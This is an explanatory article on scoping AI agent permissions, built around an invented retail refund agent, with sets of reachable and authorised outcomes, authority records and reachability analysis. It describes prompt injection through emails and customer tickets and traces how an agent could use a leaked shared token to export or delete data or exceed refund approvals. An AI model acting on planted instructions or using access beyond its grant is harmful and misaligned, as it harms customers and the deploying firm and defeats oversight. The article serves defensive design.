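# Setting an AI agent's permissions: what it can reach, what it may do and what can be undone

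## Why what an agent can do differs from what it may do

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that chooses and takes actions through software tools. Organisations use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents. For this work, an agent needs access to real systems such as files, databases, mailboxes and payment services. Its permissions determine how far this access goes and on what terms. Engineers began working on which programs may access which data before agents existed, when several people first shared one computer, and much of what they learned still applies.

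An organisation that deploys an agent has to know what the agent can do, what it may do, and what someone could put right afterwards. Inferring an agent's permission from its access is unsafe, though people tend to do so because a working office login usually means that somebody wanted the employee to have it. Foster (2026) points out in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that an agent's ability to send an email, spend money or delete a database does not give it authority to do so in pursuit of every goal.

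### How a model's text becomes an action

A language model by itself produces text. Other software, which engineers call the harness, has to act on that text before it can change anything. Liu's 2026 report for the United Nations University, *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, defines the harness as the infrastructure that mediates between the model's output and external action, keeps state between model calls, limits which actions go through, and handles memory and recovery outside the model.

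An agent's action begins when the harness sends the model a prompt containing the instructions, the task, the history so far and a description of each available tool. The model's reply may include a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values to use with it, such as an order number and £32 for a refund. The harness parses the call and applies whatever permission checks its builders gave it. If the call passes, the harness sends a request to an outside system, together with a credential (a password, key or token that shows whose account the request comes from). The outside system checks the credential and carries out the request, for example by paying the refund or deleting a record. The harness then adds the result to the history and calls the model again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this cycle to planning, acting and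 observing, and counts a system as an agent only if it has this loop.

An agent's prompt changes how likely it is to take an action, but the harness, the credentials and the outside systems determine whether it can. For example, a prompt might tell an agent to "ask a supervisor before refunding more than £50". This instruction only influences the text the model produces. The payment provider receives the sum and a valid credential, but not the prompt. If the model produces a call for a larger refund without asking, the customer gets the money unless a check in the harness or at the provider stops it.

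Reid and colleagues use "harness" only for the software that runs the loop and call the software that supplies the tools a "scaffold". Liu uses "harness" for both. The wider sense is more useful for permissions because the list of tools and the credentials behind them together determine what the agent can do.

### Reachable, authorised, recoverable

The unit of analysis here is the outcome, meaning a change or disclosure that matters to the organisation, described by its result and not by the tool that produced it. "The customer table has left the company" is an outcome, and an agent could produce it with an export command or a long series of single-record lookups. Describing results matters because an engineer can close one route and leave another open to the same result. This is partly why *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found that the permission modes of coding agents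 did not correspond neatly to the outcomes those agents could produce.

The **reachable set**, R, holds every outcome that the agent can bring about by some sequence of actions in its actual configuration, whether or not anyone intended it. This set is hard to determine because an outcome may take several steps to reach. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey by Saltzer and Schroeder, illustrates the difficulty by asking whether there is any way a user called O'Hara could access file X. Looking him up in the file's access list does not settle the question, because he may be able to change the list, or change the rule about who may change the list, and so on up.

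The **authorised set**, A, also called the agent's admissible habitat, is the set of outcomes the organisation permits the agent to bring about for a stated role and task. This authority comes from a principal, which is a person, agent or organisation that holds authority and to which others can attribute actions. Authority depends on the role as much as on who holds it. In an airline example from Saltzer and Schroeder, two employees work from the same records but have different authorised sets. A reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for his own flights. The airline may want to keep that list from reservation staff so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management.

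The form of an action can matter too. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) observes that the same content may be acceptable as a draft but forbidden as a sent message. The paper deliberately uses "authorized" in a narrow sense, to mean only that an explicit policy now in force allows the action. The policy may still be unwise or unjust.

With the two sets in hand, two gaps follow by subtraction:

- **Excess reach** is R − A, the outcomes that are reachable but not authorised.
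- **Shortfall** is A − R, the outcomes that are authorised but not reachable.

If R = A, both gaps are empty.

Recoverability is a separate matter. An action is **recoverable** if someone able and entitled to do so can reverse the harm, or make up for it, before the loss becomes final. Any of these conditions can fail on its own. A backup may exist that nobody on duty has the right to restore, or a bank may agree to recall a payment a day after the recipient has spent it. A public notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes an August 2026 case in which a booking agent removed another customer from a gym's waiting list and could not reverse the change.

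An action can be possible but forbidden, such as erasing a database table that the agent only needs to read. It can also be permitted but impossible, because nobody connected the system that performs it. An action that is both possible and permitted can still be irreversible. For example, an agent allowed to email a customer might send her someone else's address. Comparing what the agent can do with what it may do would not flag that email, since sending it is both possible and permitted.

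People with authority decide what an agent may do (A). What it can reach (R) depends on how the system is configured, and somebody has to test for it. Whether an action can be undone depends on backups, settlement times and the willingness of other firms to help. Any of the three can change while the others stay the same. An engineer who leaves a new token on a server enlarges R but not A, and a backup job that silently fails makes an action unrecoverable even though the agent's access and authority haven't changed.

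### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The oldest rule for handling excess reach is least privilege. In Saltzer and Schroeder's version, every program and every user should work with only the privileges the job requires. They meant the rule to guard against accidents as much as attacks. A program with little access does little damage when it goes wrong, and if someone later suspects misuse of a privilege, there are fewer programs to audit. In the notation above, following the rule means keeping R − A empty.

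*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a permissions problem through what Hardy calls a nearly true story. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) in a directory named SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on how people used the programming language in a file in SYSX, so Tymshare's engineers gave it permission to write files in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for his debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed the write, which destroyed the billing information.

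Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but someone with access to that directory might legitimately want output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written and, although it had not changed, became wrong when the engineers added the licence.

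He said the problem was that the compiler "serves two masters". It had one authority from the user who ran it and another from its licence, and it had no way to specify which it was using for a given write. Such a program is called a confused deputy. It has real privileges, and someone gets it to use them for the wrong party.

Least privilege would have limited the damage, because the compiler needed access to one file and had it for a whole directory. But as Hardy warns, even if the compiler had been permitted to write only to the statistics file, a user could still have named that file and destroyed the statistics. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. With capabilities, the compiler holds one for the statistics file, and the user hands over another for the debugging file. A user with no right to the billing records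 has no capability for them to hand over.

### Why agents strain rules written for staff and fixed programs

Most company access rules are written for employees or for programs that do the same thing every time, and agents don't fit either description well.

Employees usually have more access than they use. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that organisations tolerate this because professional judgement, supervision, separation of duties, and the prospect of losing a job or a reputation also restrain people. A clerk who is technically able and formally entitled to do something may still hold back because the circumstances look odd. Some of these restraints can be built into software. Separation of duties can become an independent approval, and a written procedure can become a rule that a machine enforces. Shajari sees no straightforward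 equivalent for the rest, because an agent has no career to protect and can't be relied on to notice the exceptional case. This is an argument about institutions and not a measurement, but national cyber agencies support it. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued jointly with agencies from other countries, lists privilege, behaviour and accountability as separate kinds of risk. In a passage quoted in ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*, the agencies warn that governance built for human actors does not always carry over to autonomous agents.

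Foster distinguishes a process, which executes a program, from an agent, which pursues a goal. An automated trading system, for example, follows strategies that analysts defined, so a reviewer can read and test them before the system trades. An agent works out its course of action while it runs, using the goal, its memory, what it has just observed and the available tools. Foster grants that planning software did something similar decades ago, but engineers first had to give it an explicit model of every action and its effects. Today's agents work without such a model. They may combine tools in ways that nobody foresaw, and they have to work out while acting what a tool will do and whether an action is reversible. A reviewer therefore cannot predict from an agent's code what it will do, and it is safer to assume that the agent may try any course of action its configuration does not block.

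An agent's speed increases the damage that can result from the gap between what it can do and what it may do. Foster notes that designers of services for human users often assume requests will arrive at human pace, with a human's grasp of context and for human purposes. A clerk who misreads the refund policy might issue six wrong refunds before a colleague notices. An agent in a loop could issue several hundred in the same afternoon, each individually valid.

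An agent can also be misdirected by what it reads. Ordinary software keeps the instructions it runs separate from the data it stores, such as a customer's message. A language model takes in both as one stream of text, so a sentence in an email can work as a command. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, planting instructions in material that an agent will process. ASD gives the example of phishing emails that induce an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Such an attack involves no break-in of the kind security tools usually look for, because the agent uses only access that it legitimately holds.

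This is a harder form of Hardy's problem. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Engineers could repair the compiler by separating its two authorities, but a model has no boundary between instructions and data, and he doubts it ever will. Training a model to rank its operator's instructions above text that looks like an instruction makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. He advises judging an agent that calls tools by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. That worst case lies somewhere in R, however carefully the organisation has written A.

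### A refund agent

An invented example makes the sets concrete. An online retailer deploys an agent to handle refund requests. Customers open tickets, and the agent reads each ticket and acts on it. It has:

- a shell, which runs commands on a company server;
- an order-database tool with read and write access;
- a refund tool, connected to a payment provider that refuses to return more than £500 on any one order, in one payment or several;
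- an email tool;
- one service token, shared with other software and readable from the shell.

The retailer stores its refund limits in the order database. A separate firm runs the warehouse system, which the agent can't reach with either its tools or the token. The retailer wants a supervisor to approve refunds above £50, but so far that requirement exists only as an instruction in the prompt.

| No. | Outcome | Authorised (A) | Reachable (R) | Reason for the entry under R |
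|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the order on the ticket | Yes | Yes | Order-database tool |
| 2 | Read that customer's contact details | Yes | Yes | Order-database tool |
| 3 | Refund up to £50 | Yes | Yes | Refund tool |
| 4 | Refund £50 to £500 | Yes, with approval | Yes, with or without approval | Refund tool; nothing outside the prompt checks for approval |
| 5 | Refund above £500 | No | No | The payment provider refuses |
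| 6 | Cancel an unshipped order | Yes | No | No access to the warehouse system |
| 7 | Email that customer | Yes | Yes | Email tool |
| 8 | Email all customers | No | Yes | The email tool accepts any list of addresses |
| 9 | Export the customer table | No | Yes | The database tool reads every row, and the shell can send files out |
| 10 | Delete order records | No | Yes | The database tool has write access |
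| 11 | Change the refund limits | No | Yes | The limits are rows in the same database |
| 12 | Create a new credential | No | Yes | The token carries the right to issue credentials |

Written as sets:

A = {1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7}, six outcomes

R = {1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12}, ten outcomes

The two sets share five outcomes: 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. The excess reach, R − A, is {8, 9, 10, 11, 12}, and the shortfall, A − R, is {6}. Outcome 5 is in neither set. The agent can't reach it even by rewriting the retailer's limits, because the payment provider enforces the £500 ceiling.

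So the retailer never authorised half of what this agent can do. This can happen without anyone there being reckless. The email tool that lets the agent answer one customer also lets it email all of them, and the database access it needs to look up an order also covers the whole customer table and the refund limits. A customer who hides instructions in a ticket could try to steer the agent towards any of the five unauthorised actions.

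The one action the agent is allowed but unable to take, stopping a parcel, also causes problems. Suppose a customer asks to cancel an order that has not shipped. The agent can mark the order as cancelled in the database and issue a refund, but the warehouse then sends the goods anyway. A quick fix would be to give the agent an administrator's login to the warehouse system. The agent could then stop the parcel, but it could also do everything else an administrator can do there, which it is not allowed to do.

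The count scores outcome 4 as a match, even though the agent can reach that outcome without the approval it needs. It also gives every outcome the same weight, so an unwanted mailing to all customers adds as much to the excess as the loss of the order records. Finally, it doesn't measure whether the retailer could undo an outcome. A backup might restore orders that the agent deleted without authority, but an email that gives the right customer the wrong details is both authorised and reachable, and it can't be undone once she has read it.

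## Writing down what the agent is authorised to do

The refund agent's table has only a "yes" or "no" for each outcome under A, with a note about approval beside one of them, which is too little to check an action against. The entry "Refund up to £50: yes" doesn't show who at the retailer decided this, whether the £50 applies to each payment or to each order, or whether the decision still holds in March. Until somebody settles these points, two careful people could disagree about whether a given refund was in A, and R − A has no definite value.

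The first job is to turn a role ("refund agent") and a task ("settle refund tickets") into a written grant of authority. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses the word "mandate" for a record of what an agent may do on a principal's behalf, including its goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and constraints. The principal creates a mandate by authorising the agent and can revoke it.

### The fields of the record

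*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) bases its account of delegation on the old principle that a delegate gains no entitlement of its own and only exercises one that the principal already has. A team leader whose own refund limit is £200 therefore can't give an agent a limit of £500, even if the refund tool's settings allow it. The record should include who granted the authority and where she got it.

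It should then state on whose behalf the agent acts. The refund agent reads customers' requests but acts for the retailer, so a customer can request a refund but not authorise one. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom, from delegation, which limits the authority passed on. A retailer needs both, because an auditor who knows that the refund agent made a payment also needs to know how much it was allowed to pay.

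The written authorisation should also state the purposes for which the agent may act. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats delegation as a contractual relationship that covers who may act for whom, under what constraints and for what purposes. If a user sends an agent to read websites for her and it also collects training data for the company that made its model, *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* counts this as overstepping, even though she wanted it to read the websites. Similarly, the refund agent may look up a customer's address to answer her ticket but not to build a mailing list.

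The next things to write down are the outcomes and the resources they apply to. "Read contact details" has to mean only the details of the customer on the open ticket. Some existing formats are weak at specifying this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, suggests recording an agent's scope in fields for allowed tools, latest time, maximum cost and constraints on tools, plus free text. A list of allowed tools can't separate outcome 7 (email that customer) from outcome 8 (email all customers), because both use the email tool, so the constraints or the free text would have to distinguish them.

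The refund limit should apply to the whole order, because a limit of £50 per payment would let the agent make ten payments on one order before the payment provider's £500 ceiling stopped it. *Toward a Science of Intent* makes the general point that authorising each step does not authorise the sequence. A company may let an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but forbid her to do both in one workflow. A daily limit is also sensible, because 300 refunds of £50 in one afternoon would total £15,000 without breaking any per-order limit.

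The record also needs to state when the authorisation starts and ends, and who can approve anything above its limits. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), Alice allows her agent to trade up to $50,000 between two stated times. Choosing which actions need further approval, and ensuring that the approver properly considers them, is a separate design problem.

Last, someone has to answer for the result. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* separates ownership from delegation, so Alice remains the accountable owner of her agent after its permission to trade has ended. For companies dealing with British consumers, the law largely settles which business is responsible. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, warns in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for what its agent does just as it is for what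 an employee does, even if another firm designed or supplied the agent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. The retailer still has to decide which of its staff reads the complaints and changes the limits, and the record should name that person's post.

### Permission, power and ability

The phrase "the agent can give refunds" combines three different questions. Computing researchers who write rules for software usually separate them using the work of Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal scholar. According to *Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026), Hohfeld found that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things without noticing.

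*Anchoring Distributed Agency* (Boer and Sileno, 2026) divides Hohfeld's legal relations into two families. The first concerns what people must or need not do. If a customer has a claim to a refund, the retailer has a duty to pay it, and the claim and the duty are the same relation described from each side. A person who has no duty to refrain from an act has a privilege to do it, which is close to the ordinary idea of **permission**. The second family concerns changes to these relations. A person has a **power** if she can deliberately change someone's legal position, as an owner does when she transfers her property. Computing researchers often call this institutional power, and it can come from a company's rules as well as from law. The paper adds **ability**, which is whether the agent can carry out the act.

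An auction shows how the three fit together. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) uses one to introduce eFLINT, a programming language for legal and organisational rules. Anyone in the room can raise a hand, but only a registered bidder's hand counts as a bid. When the auctioneer ends the bidding, the highest bidder has a duty to pay. In eFLINT, an institutional act can break the rules and still take effect. If someone other than the auctioneer opens the bidding on a watch, the program reports a violation, but the watch is still put up for auction.

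A £200 refund works in a similar way. The agent can pay it because the payment provider accepts the call, but it has permission only after a supervisor approves. The payment can also change what the retailer and customer owe each other, for instance by settling the customer's claim for a faulty kettle. If the agent pays without approval, it has broken the retailer's rule, but the customer has her money and probably no longer has a claim. The retailer has nobody to discipline and may not be able to ask for the money back.

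Considering power also reveals a weakness in the table of twelve outcomes. The agent can't pay a refund above £500 (outcome 5), but it could email a customer promising her £800. Whether that promise binds the retailer depends on national law. UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a United Nations template that countries can adopt, gives some idea of the likely arguments. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome doesn't by itself change this. An optional article protects that person if they could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that they didn't expect it. A customer who had planted hidden instructions in her ticket would clearly know that the retailer didn't expect the promise. The retailer would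 still have to show that it could not reasonably have expected it, which may be difficult if it already knew about prompt injection.

So the retailer should restrict what the agent may promise by email as well as what it may pay. A list that covers only payments and database writes would leave out those promises.

### Checking powers against a process

An event during a job can change one of permission, power and ability without changing the other two. Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, propose a formal model for finding where this happens. They use a simplified story, loosely inspired by a real dispute over a Star Wars Lego collection. An owner hands goods to a broker, who has a contractual power to sell them on the owner's behalf. The owner can end the arrangement, and if the broker becomes insolvent, a creditor can seize the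 goods.

The lower layer of the model is a Petri net, a diagram that engineers use to describe processes. Its places hold tokens, and its transitions stand for actions. A token in the place *goods* means that the goods are still there. The marking, M, is the arrangement of all the tokens at one moment. A marking enables a transition if every input place holds enough tokens. When the transition fires, it removes tokens from its input places and adds tokens to its output places. The net also lists which agents can perform each action. An agent a can perform transition t, written can_M(a, t), if a is on the list for t and M enables t. In the story, the broker can sell only when the owner has instructed him, the mandate is still active and the goods are still there.

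The upper layer, I, is the set of powers and duties now in force, such as pow(broker, sell) or duty(broker, sell). A policy changes this set as actions happen. If Act(t) and Deact(t) are the positions that action t switches on and off, the new set is

I′ = (I − Deact(t)) ∪ Act(t)

A pair (M, I) then describes the whole situation at one moment. Starting from the initial pair, one can try every enabled action, record each resulting pair, and repeat the process from each new pair. This produces the governed reachability graph, which contains every combination of physical and institutional state that the process can reach. If the number of tokens and positions is limited, the graph is finite, so in principle a computer can check all of it.

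Marino and colleagues apply two tests to each pair:

- **Legitimacy**: whatever an agent can do now, it holds an active power that covers it. In symbols, if can_M(a, t), then some power of a in I covers t.
- **Groundedness**: for every active power or duty, its holder has at least one way to exercise it that is possible now or could become possible later.

The table follows the broker through the story. The creditor's action "bankrupt" puts him into insolvency.

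| What has happened | Able to sell? | Power to sell? | Duty to sell? | Defect in the broker's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Not yet | Yes | No | None |
| Owner instructs | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Owner instructs, broker sells | No, goods sold | Yes | No | A power he can't use (groundedness) |
| Owner instructs, creditor bankrupts | Yes | No | Yes | An ability with no power behind it (legitimacy) |
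| Owner instructs, creditor bankrupts and seizes | No, goods seized | No | Yes | A duty he can't perform (groundedness) |

In the fourth row, bankruptcy ends the broker's power to sell under the policy. But he keeps the goods and the token for his mandate, so he can still take a buyer's money and hand over the Lego. He also still has a duty to sell, which he no longer has the power to fulfil, because the rules cancel that duty only when a sale happens. Nobody has misbehaved yet, so the defect comes from the design, and it appears only if the bankruptcy happens before the sale.

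Marino and colleagues also prove that no change of policy alters what anyone is able to do. The rules only switch powers and duties on and off, whereas ability depends on the tokens and the list of agents, so every sequence of actions that was possible before a policy change is still possible after it. Removing an ability with no power behind it therefore requires changing the process itself. In the example, they make bankruptcy use up the mandate token, after which the broker can't sell. They fix the unusable power by adding a rule that a sale ends that power.

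A designer could also pass the legitimacy test by granting the missing power, but Marino and colleagues allow this only if there is an independent reason to grant it. Otherwise, a designer could fix any unauthorised action by authorising it. They also note that a process in which nobody can do anything passes both tests, so a repair must keep the intended endings possible, which here are a sale, a termination and a seizure.

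The result means that no wording of the retailer's policy will remove outcomes 8 to 12 from R for the refund agent. Cancelling an unshipped order (outcome 6) fails the groundedness test because the agent has the authority to do it but no way to use that authority. The model also adds time, which the sets R and A lacked. Suppose the agent refunds £40 for a returned coat. The provider would still pay out another £460 on that order. Unless the first refund uses up part of the agent's authority, the agent could refund the coat twice and stay within the rules both times.

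There is little evidence for the method so far. Marino and colleagues work through one small example, repair it by hand, and leave efficient checking of larger systems to future work. Someone also has to draw the net, which is much harder for an agent with shell access than for a broker selling a box of Lego. The model also doesn't settle whether an act done without power takes effect, so it doesn't establish whether the buyer owns what the bankrupt broker sold him.

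### Turning a vague request into bounded authority

Marino and colleagues start from an existing policy, but often an agent receives just a sentence, and someone has to work out what that sentence authorises. *Toward a Science of Intent* proposes doing this with four "contracts", meaning written specifications that bind the agent, not legal agreements. Its main example is the request "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting."

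The semantic contract defines what the request means: which traveller and which trip, when the meeting now begins, and what counts as success (arriving before it starts, in the same cabin class). If the new meeting time is missing, the agent asks for it. The evidentiary contract allows the agent to rely only on the current booking, the current travel policy, an approved employee profile and airline availability less than 15 minutes old. The procedural contract requires the agent to retrieve the booking, check the policy, search for alternatives, compare fares and place a hold, which it releases if it then fails to get approval. The institutional contract lets the agent act alone only on a domestic trip in the same cabin, with a fare increase of at most $200. The agent must refer international travel, visa risks and larger increases to a person.

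An action falls within the agent's "delegation envelope" only if it satisfies all four contracts. Inside the envelope, the agent may hold a fare and draft a notice to the traveller. The agent asks if a fare is close to the cap, and it needs approval to buy a ticket. An agent that finds a good flight for $150 more is still outside the envelope if it compared the fare with last year's travel policy.

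This last case is relevant to the refund agent. Most of the fields described above belong to the institutional contract, but the agent's authority to pay £32 also depends on where that figure came from. The agent should take it from the order record, not from the customer's account of what she paid. However, the agent's database tool has write access, so the agent could alter the record that is supposed to justify the payment.

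For the many conditions that need interpretation, *Toward a Science of Intent* offers a probabilistic version. The agent may act if the probability that all four contracts hold is above a threshold, which rises with the severity of the action. For illustration, a company might require 90% for holding a fare and 99% for buying one. Estimating this probability is difficult. If the model that proposes the action also makes the estimate, it may give a high probability even when it has misread the task.

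*Toward a Science of Intent* is a conceptual proposal and reports no experiment. Its main prediction, that clarifying an ambiguous request helps more than giving the model extra time to think, is untested. Its two authors are executives at a company that develops products along these lines. Filling in four specifications still has a modest benefit even if the prediction is wrong, because an empty field is easy to see and somebody can then decide whether the agent should ask.

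### Can anyone list open-ended work in advance?

One objection to writing down an agent's authority is that people use agents precisely for work they can't specify. *Overlaying Governance* notes that agents discover tools and other agents while they run, and concludes that access rules which assume a predefined set of states are impractical. Boer and Sileno draw on law to make a similar point. Engineers mostly design for the expected case, but a legal system is organised around the exceptional case, in which somebody complains. Institutions exist to deal with what nobody could anticipate, so nobody can do all the interpreting in advance.

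The usual reply is to limit the outcomes and leave the steps open. OpenAI's *Model Spec* says that asking a user to confirm every step would often be impractical. It requires a shared understanding of which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. In one of its examples, a user wants a trip to London from 15 to 18 March, with a hotel near Canary Wharf. Before booking anything, the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget, a 24-hour time limit and the use of the user's saved travel account for all payments. These terms don't list which flights and hotels the assistant may compare, but if it keeps to them, the user can't lose more than $4,000. It must get her approval before going beyond them, even if doing so seems to be in her interest.

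This works well for money, recipients, records and dates, because software can count them. It works less well when the boundary depends on meaning. *Toward a Science of Intent* gives the example of "modernize this service", which has no clear boundary until someone specifies what behaviour must survive the changes, what the release includes and which tests it has to pass. Sometimes nobody can specify this before the work begins. The agent then has to judge whether it has reached the boundary, and its judgement may be wrong for the same reasons it needed a boundary.

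To test for this weakness before deployment, *Toward a Science of Intent* suggests rewording a specification without changing its meaning and comparing the actions each version permits. If the two versions together permit ten actions of equal weight and disagree about two of them, the specification's stability is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. A cap of £50 should score close to 1, while an instruction to "be reasonable about late returns" would probably score lower.

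A sensible default is for the agent to ask before pursuing any outcome that isn't in the record. This keeps A finite even though nobody can foresee all the tasks. Asking takes time, though, and OpenAI warns that if the scope is so narrow that even trivial actions need confirmation, users may learn to confirm everything. On balance, the objection holds against a list of steps but mostly fails against a list of bounded outcomes. Boer and Sileno are right, however, that some cases will arise that nobody thought to include. They ask how a challenge to any automated decision reaches someone with the power to revise it, and an authority record should include the answer.

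### Conflicts, unwritten norms and bad rules

Careful drafting doesn't help when two rules apply and the agent can't follow both. In an example from *Toward a Science of Intent*, an evidence policy requires a source that a privacy policy forbids the agent to use. Marino and colleagues assume that someone has resolved such conflicts before the model begins. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that ranks the company's own rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. When two instructions have equal rank, the *Model Spec* lets the later one prevail. That is reasonable when a user changes her mind, but it is a poor way to choose between a privacy policy and an evidence policy, because the newer policy isn't necessarily the more important one. The agent can notice the conflict and ask, but someone with authority over both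 policies has to settle it.

Other norms are not in any policy. An experienced clerk at the retailer may know not to send a cheerful "How did we do?" email to a man returning a present he had bought for his late wife. A written rule for this would either miss most similar cases or cover many that are quite different. *Toward a Science of Intent* recommends exposing the lack of a rule instead of inventing one. This works only if the agent, or someone who reviews its work, notices that a rule is missing.

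A rule can be clear and still be bad. Suppose the retailer writes "close any ticket for more than £500" because its payment provider refuses amounts that large. The agent can follow this rule correctly and still leave a customer with a faulty £700 washing machine without an answer. A clerk might question the rule after a second complaint, but an agent may keep applying it until somebody checks. None of these closures counts as excess reach, because the retailer authorised them all. However, the CMA tells businesses that use refund agents to take account of consumers' statutory rights, for example over faulty goods, as well as the terms of their own contracts. Under UNCITRAL's model law, using an automated system is not by itself an excuse for breaking the law.

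### The refund agent's authority record

The retailer could replace the column of yeses and noes with the following record. The posts, dates and daily limit are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Granted by | Head of customer service |
| Source of her authority | Delegation from the finance director, covering refunds up to £500 an order, cancellations and letters to customers |
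| Acts for | The retailer |
| Purpose | Settling refund tickets |
| Authorised outcomes | 1 and 2, for the order and customer on the open ticket; 3; 4, with approval; 6, if the order has not shipped; 7, to the address on file |
| Amounts | Without approval, £50 in total per order and £2,000 a day over all orders. With approval, £500 in total per order. Never more than the customer paid |
| Promises | No email may promise a refund beyond these amounts, or one that still needs approval |
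| Evidence | The order record for prices and earlier refunds; the ticket for the customer's account of what went wrong |
| Approver | A customer-service supervisor |
| Period | 1 November 2026 to 31 January 2027, unless the head of customer service withdraws it sooner |
| Must ask a supervisor | When rules conflict, when the customer may be owed more than the agent can pay, or when nothing here fits |
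| Not authorised | 5, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and any outcome missing from this record |
| Who answers | Head of customer service. Complaints go to the customer relations manager, who can reverse a decision |

A is still {1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7}, but two people should now reach the same answer about most tickets. If a customer asks for £32 on an order with no earlier refunds, the agent may pay. If she asks for £40 on an order that has already had a £30 refund, the total is £70 and a supervisor has to approve it. The agent must ask a supervisor when a customer may be owed more than it can pay, so the case of the customer with the £700 washing machine goes to a supervisor. Neither the supervisor nor the head of customer service can approve a £700 refund, so the supervisor has to take her case to the finance director, who will also need another way to pay it.

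Outcome 6 needs a temporary arrangement. The head of customer service can authorise cancellations, but she can't grant access to the warehouse system, which belongs to another firm. Under Marino and colleagues' approach, the retailer would withdraw the authority until the agent could use it. The retailer wants the agent to handle cancellations, so it keeps the entry and asks the warehouse firm for access to the cancellation function only. In the meantime, the agent passes cancellation requests to a clerk.

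## Measuring what the agent can reach

The authority record sets A for the refund agent, but the retailer still has to work out R from the system itself. A settings page shows which tools are on and which permission mode applies, but not whether data in the customer table can leave the company.

To find R, the retailer lists the outcomes that matter and everything the agent can act with, then works out which of those outcomes the agent can produce by using those things in some sequence.

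### Listing the outcomes

The list of outcomes must cover more than the authority record, because its main use is to find things nobody authorised. One way to draw it up is to go through each system and write down what the organisation would mind somebody reading, changing, deleting, sending, spending or granting there.

Each outcome also needs a test for whether it has happened. For every outcome they measure, Chen and colleagues write a "contract" that specifies the target, the starting conditions, what counts as completion and what must remain unharmed. A deployment counts only when the running application changes, so updating the code repository isn't enough. Replacing a credential counts only when the new one works and the old one has stopped working. The retailer needs a similar test for outcome 9, because "export the customer table" could mean copying one address or all of them. It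 might decide that the outcome has happened once the details of 100 customers are outside its systems.

### Listing what the agent can act with

The second list has four kinds of entry:

- **Tools**, with the operations and values that each one accepts (for the email tool, any list of addresses).
- **Credentials**, including those that the agent can read although nobody meant it to use them. Each entry should name the systems that accept the credential and what they let its holder do.
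- **Network paths**, meaning the addresses to which the agent's tools and server can send data.
- **Helper agents** that the agent can start or send work to, with their own tools and credentials.

The number of tools an agent has is a poor guide to what it can reach. Chen and colleagues audited three coding products and found that, in each, a few programmable interfaces could produce a large share of the outcomes. The most important was general command execution, which a shell provides. Through a shell, an agent can use file utilities, programming languages, database programs and network clients, so an agent with a shell and two other tools may be able to do far more than one with thirty narrow tools.

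### Working out the combinations

The next step is to turn the entries into rules of the form "with these things, the agent can get that". With the shell, the refund agent can get the shared token. With the shell and the token, it can get into the order database. Let H₀ be everything the agent has at the start. Each round then adds whatever the rules yield:

Hₖ₊₁ = Hₖ ∪ {y : some rule gives y from things in Hₖ}

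The process stops when a round adds nothing new, and R is the set of outcomes in the final H. The process must stop if the list of items is finite, because every round before the last adds at least one item.

This method assumes that using one thing never uses up another, but each refund uses up part of the payment provider's £500 ceiling. The reachability graph of Marino and colleagues tracks such changes but needs a much larger calculation. If the rules are complete, the simpler calculation can be wrong only by counting too much as reachable, which is the safer mistake when looking for excess reach.

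Two more invented details complete the refund agent's inventory. The order database accepts the shared token from any program on the company server, and the server can send data to any internet address. The agent then has at least two routes to outcome 9 and two to outcome 10:

| Outcome | Route through the database tool | Route through the shell |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Export the customer table | Read every row with the database tool, then send the rows to an outside address with the email tool | Read the shared token, log in to the database with it, copy the table to a file and send the file out over the internet |
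| 10. Delete order records | Delete the rows with the database tool | Read the shared token, log in to the database with it and delete the rows |

Suppose the retailer notices that the database tool can delete orders and decides to remove the tool. The agent now has three tools instead of four, which looks like progress. Recalculating R gives a different impression:

| What the retailer removes | R | Excess reach, R − A | Shortfall, A − R |
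|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | {1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12} | {8, 9, 10, 11, 12} | {6} |
| Database tool | {1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12} | {8, 9, 10, 11, 12} | {6} |
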